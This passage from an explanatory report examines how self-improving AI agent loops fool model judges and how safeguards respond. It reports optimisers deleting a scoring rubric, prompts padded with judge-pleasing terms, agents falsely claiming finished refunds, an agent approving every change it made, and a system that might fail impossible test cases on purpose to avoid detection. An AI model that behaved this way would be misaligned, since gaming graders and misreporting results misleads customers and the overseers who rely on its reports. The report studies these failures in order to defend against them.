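The optimiser replaced the judge's scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote unstructured text with no scores, and the software silently filled in a 3 for each one. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder prompt as the best so far.

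An invented example shows how a judge that has stopped judging can win:

| Directory | Expert | Judge with rubric | Default score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The judge with a rubric is too generous, but it correctly places D above A. The default score doesn't distinguish between directories, yet it has a third of the judge's error because it is in the middle of the scale. In Wahi's case, the original judge was already slightly worse than a constant score of 3. A developer who had first calculated the error of a constant score would have known that 0.92 was not a good result.

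### Copying the judge's words

In the compliance suites, the agent has to decide whether a clause breaks the rules, mark the offending text and explain the problem. A model judge compares the explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain technical terms. The optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding defects.

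These two percentages probably come from different sets of cases. The compliance suites have at most 19 cases each, so 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and no score out of 13 rounds to 80.0%. A change in the cases could therefore explain part of the rise, though hardly all of it.

### A judge tuned on 15 directories

Wahi also tuned the code-quality judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge gave the exact reference score for 80% of them. On the full suite of 54 directories, the judge gave the exact reference score for 51.9% with the same prompt.

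In whole numbers, the judge matched the labels on 12 of 15 directories and then on 28 of 54. If the 15 are among the 54, as Wahi's description of the labels implies, the judge matched 16 of the 39 directories it had not been tuned on, or 41%. Senior engineers scored the 15 directories, while a language model scored the other 39. Wahi had tuned that model to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. The drop may therefore partly reflect the change in who wrote the labels, as well as overfitting by the judge.

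Over four rounds, Wahi revised the judge's instructions by tightening the definitions, capping the scores for known defects and adding checking steps, but the number of matches stayed between 23 and 25. In the next round, Wahi had the judge write its reasons before its score instead of after it, and the number rose from 23 to 28. Wahi argues that a model that states a score first will then write reasons to defend it. The gain was only five directories, but repeating a test without changes typically moved the result by no more than one.

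### The safeguards

Wahi's current system, PROCTOR, keeps a model judge but limits its power:

| Safeguard | How it works | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change and a third, the Teacher, reviews it. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or edit the prompt. | An optimiser that approves its own work or searches the files for answers |
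| Mechanical checks | Code rejects a change that adds more than one example, normally more than two edits, an instruction to use outside tools, or a new output format. | The deleted rubric |
| Frozen holdout | The coordinator sets some cases aside at the start and reads only the overall pass rate on them. | Changes that help only with the training cases |
| Impossible cases | The suite includes a case whose reference answer no honest analysis would produce. | Agents that copy the answers |
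| Rollback | The coordinator restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls. | Changes that look good on paper and do harm in use |

One of the 47 contract cases was accidentally impossible to pass by reading the contract, because it required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. A score of 100% therefore showed that the agents had been reading something other than the contract. Wahi now includes such impossible cases deliberately.

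The acceptance rule combines three conditions. Let S be the current prompt, p a proposed change and S ⊕ p the prompt with the change applied. M(p) is 1 if the change passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the pass rate on the training cases. The system keeps the change only if

M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

A change that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the Teacher approves it. But an edit that adds the copied phrases would pass the first condition, because it is small and well-formed, and the third, because it raises the pass rate. Only the Teacher, a language model, could stop it. The same is true of the edit that deleted the tax rules, as long as the label remains wrong.

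R sometimes depends on a model judge, which decides which cases pass in the two suites with free-form answers and for the explanations in the compliance suites. The mechanical checks take precedence over the Teacher, but they don't control the judge that produces the pass rate. The rule also doesn't use the holdout score. The system warns when the training score rises and the holdout score doesn't, but it can still keep the change. Because the last condition uses ≥, changes that have no effect can accumulate in the prompt.

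#### What the safeguards stopped

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 interventions by the automatic safeguards. Six undid changes that the Teacher had approved but that made the agent worse, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three more blocked instructions to use outside tools. The other four are less convincing. Two concerned changes that added too many examples, though the optimiser's instructions had permitted up to three. One concerned the deleted rubric, which only a human audit caught, according to another passage in the paper. The last concerned the copied answers, which a badly written test exposed by luck.

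Most of the holdouts contained four to eight cases, too few to detect anything but a very large drop in the pass rate. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 holdout cases. Wahi considers this the one result that supports a claim of real improvement, although the holdout gain amounts to only two cases.

Wahi acknowledges that risks remain. The Teacher reads text that another model wrote to get its approval. After a rejection, the optimiser can revise its draft up to three times and keeps a record of the Teacher's objections, so it may learn to get drafts approved without fixing the fault. The check for tool use detects only the wordings on its list. A system that cheats could also fail the impossible case on purpose to avoid detection.

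One person wrote this report about their own system, with one family of models, one run per result and no public code or data. It is good evidence that these failures can happen, and several of them follow from the way the scoring worked, but it can't show how common they are. Wahi also didn't run the same loops with and without the safeguards, so the benefit of each safeguard is unknown.

### How well judges agree with people

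On ordinary work, a good judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 attempts at smartphone tasks. The best judge matched the final human label on 90.9% of them, while pairs of human graders agreed on 88.4% before discussing their differences. Detailed criteria seem to help, as *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports 96% agreement on 941 separate decisions. In *ParaAgent* (2026), the judge that supplies the training reward agreed with people on 81 to 89% of verdicts, depending on the question.

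Training with a more accurate judge can also produce a better agent. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with different judges, the ranking of the agents matched the ranking of the judges by accuracy.

Judges are more reliable about averages than about single cases. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared a judge's scores with those of two experts for one type of reasoning about experiments. The judge's correlations with the experts were 0.86 and 0.92 for whole models, but 0.59 and 0.72 for individual answers. The experts' own scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.65, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The difference still matters for a learning agent, which may choose a prompt by its average grade but write a lesson after a single grade.

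#### Confident failures

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found much worse results when the agent says it has finished a task but hasn't. For instance, an airline's agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way, but the database has no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark behind the banking tasks. The agents failed 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures.

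Five judges, run with several prompts, had to separate these false successes from real ones. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. On a second benchmark, the judges received only a list of the agent's actions and had to separate false successes from admitted failures. The best score there was 0.54. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

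This result is compatible with high overall agreement. If a judge accepted all 616 false successes and graded every other conversation correctly, it would be right 93.8% of the time. A developer who checked it on a random sample would probably be satisfied, but a loop that rewarded the judge's approval could teach an agent to announce success more often.

The judges relied heavily on the agent's own words. Phrases claiming that the task was complete raised the judges' estimates of completion by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the claims were true. A simple program trained to recognise word patterns reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. Advani recommends such programs for choosing which conversations people should review. They would be a poor training target because an agent could also learn to avoid the words they detect.

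False claims were also rarer where the simulated customer could check them. They made up only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the customer could see whether the repair had worked, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking caused the difference.

#### A loop that worked

Loops guided by a model judge can improve an agent. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to turn written comments from people who had watched an agent work into grading criteria. Human reviewers marked 92% of the resulting judge's ratings as fully correct. The team then used the judge to improve an agent's prompt for a puzzle game where the player can change the rules by moving words. People commented on six of the 40 puzzles. The agent's success rate over all 40 rose by about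 20%, although the loop never used that rate as its target. The rate dipped in the third stage, when the agent began to overthink.

The criteria in this loop came from people's comments on actual attempts, and the game provided an independent record of wins. That record makes the gain credible and also made the later dip visible.

### Agents that grade their own progress

Some loops have no separate judge, and the agent itself decides whether its latest change was an improvement. Park and Choi compared this arrangement with two others. Their agent edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A program simulated the visitors and counted the signups, and the agent had no access to the program or its count. In each run, the agent made six successive changes, and a gate decided whether to keep each one.

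One of three gates decided which changes were kept: the agent's own verdict, the verdict of a stronger model that read the complete files and all the changes, or the number of signups. Across three runs with each gate, the agent made 54 changes. It claimed that every one was an improvement, but 30 brought no gain.

| Gate | Changes kept | Kept without a gain | Real improvements rejected | Signups at the best point | Signups at the end |
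|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own verdict | 18 of 18 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 9 of 18 | 4 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 8 of 18 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All three arrangements started from about 33 signups and improved quickly, because the original site had obvious faults. The agent then made changes that sounded reasonable, such as adding customer quotes, but many of them reduced signups. The last row contains zeros because that gate kept a change only if signups rose. The stronger model was stricter than the agent, but it still rejected some helpful changes and accepted some harmful ones, including a redesigned page header that reduced signups by 23.

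Park and Choi then gave the agent a task whose requirements anyone could check in the files, such as a form with an email field and exactly three steps. The same model now accepted no useless changes, while half the changes the agent approved for itself were useless. So the model could judge changes, but on the first task the files didn't contain the evidence it needed. Telling the agent the exact number of signups made little difference, since it still ended with 110 when it learned only whether the gate had accepted its change.

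This is a small pilot with simulated visitors. Their decisions depended on four features of the site, and Park and Choi chose how much each one counted, so the size of the gap reflects their choices. The signup count also had no random noise. On a real site, a gate based on one day's signups would sometimes keep a change that did well by chance and reject a good one.

A signup count is also a proxy. In one run, the stronger model rejected a change that would have raised signups by seven by removing a verification step. Its reason was that the site would gain unverified accounts, and a real business might well have agreed.

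Park and Choi began the work after seeing a similar pattern in a live web service. Over six weeks, an agent accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. The agent was rewarding itself for new analysis, and it switched to releasing changes once a separate program required real results. The case covers one service and has no comparison, and Park and Choi treat it only as motivation.

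### Asking an expert first

*Agent Gym* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), from Google Cloud, proposes a design in which a model suggests changes and a person decides which to keep. The original agent stays unchanged, and an added layer of rules corrects its output.

In the refund example, a supervisor would open Monday's failed case and explain the mistake in plain language. A model would turn the explanation into a rule that changes the destination to the gift card if the customer paid with one and the agent chose a bank card. Ordinary code would then check that the rule has a valid form and applies to Monday's case, and find which other past cases it would affect. If the rule also affected ordinary refunds, the model would get up to three attempts to narrow it. The supervisor would see the resulting rule, with a warning if it was still too broad, and approve or reject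 it.

Code also determines when a stored rule applies, so the same case always triggers the same rules. A rule can insert a fixed value or call a model to work out the correction. The system backs up all the rules before each change, and staff can switch off a single rule without affecting the others.

The approval step protects against plainly wrong rules, but the expert relies on a sample of past cases to see a rule's side effects, and a small sample can easily miss a rare side effect. Experts also have limited time, and the system doesn't yet track which rules have stopped being useful. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues have built the system for one task, invoice processing, and report no measurements of how much it improves an agent's work.

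### Changing at once or in stages

An agent that updates itself at run time can quickly apply what it learns, but customers use the new version before anyone has tested it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises against this in *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, because noisy feedback can make an agent worse and an automatic update can spread the damage to every copy in use. It recommends that developers collect feedback from live use, test possible changes offline, and release the best one gradually, an approach it sums up as "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime".

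Suppose the supplier of the refund agent handles 10,000 refunds a day, and a bad update raises the share of wrong refunds from 2% to 6%. If every copy updates at once, customers receive 400 additional wrong refunds on the first day. If the supplier first sends 5% of cases to the new version, that version handles 500 refunds and gets about 30 wrong instead of 10. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, so the supplier can notice the problem after one day and about 20 additional wrong refunds.

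Gradual release works only if someone counts wrong refunds. If the supplier watches a judge's grades or customers' ratings instead, a version that refunds everyone may look better, much as the flattering version of GPT-4o did well in its A/B test. Gradual release is also harder to apply to notes that an agent writes separately for each customer, because no two copies receive the same update.

In *Agent Gym*, an approved rule applies to the next case without a new release of the agent, but only after it has passed the automatic checks and a person has read it. A developer could also let an agent use a new note immediately within one customer's account, but require tests before sharing it with other customers.

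Both approaches need a way to undo changes. Kwatra and colleagues store every version of the prompt, and PROCTOR returns to the last good one when a change fails. Restoring a file doesn't recover money already paid out or remove lessons that other agents have copied. Someone also has to notice that the agent has become worse. Park and Choi's self-grading agent would never have triggered a rollback, because it had recorded every change as an improvement.
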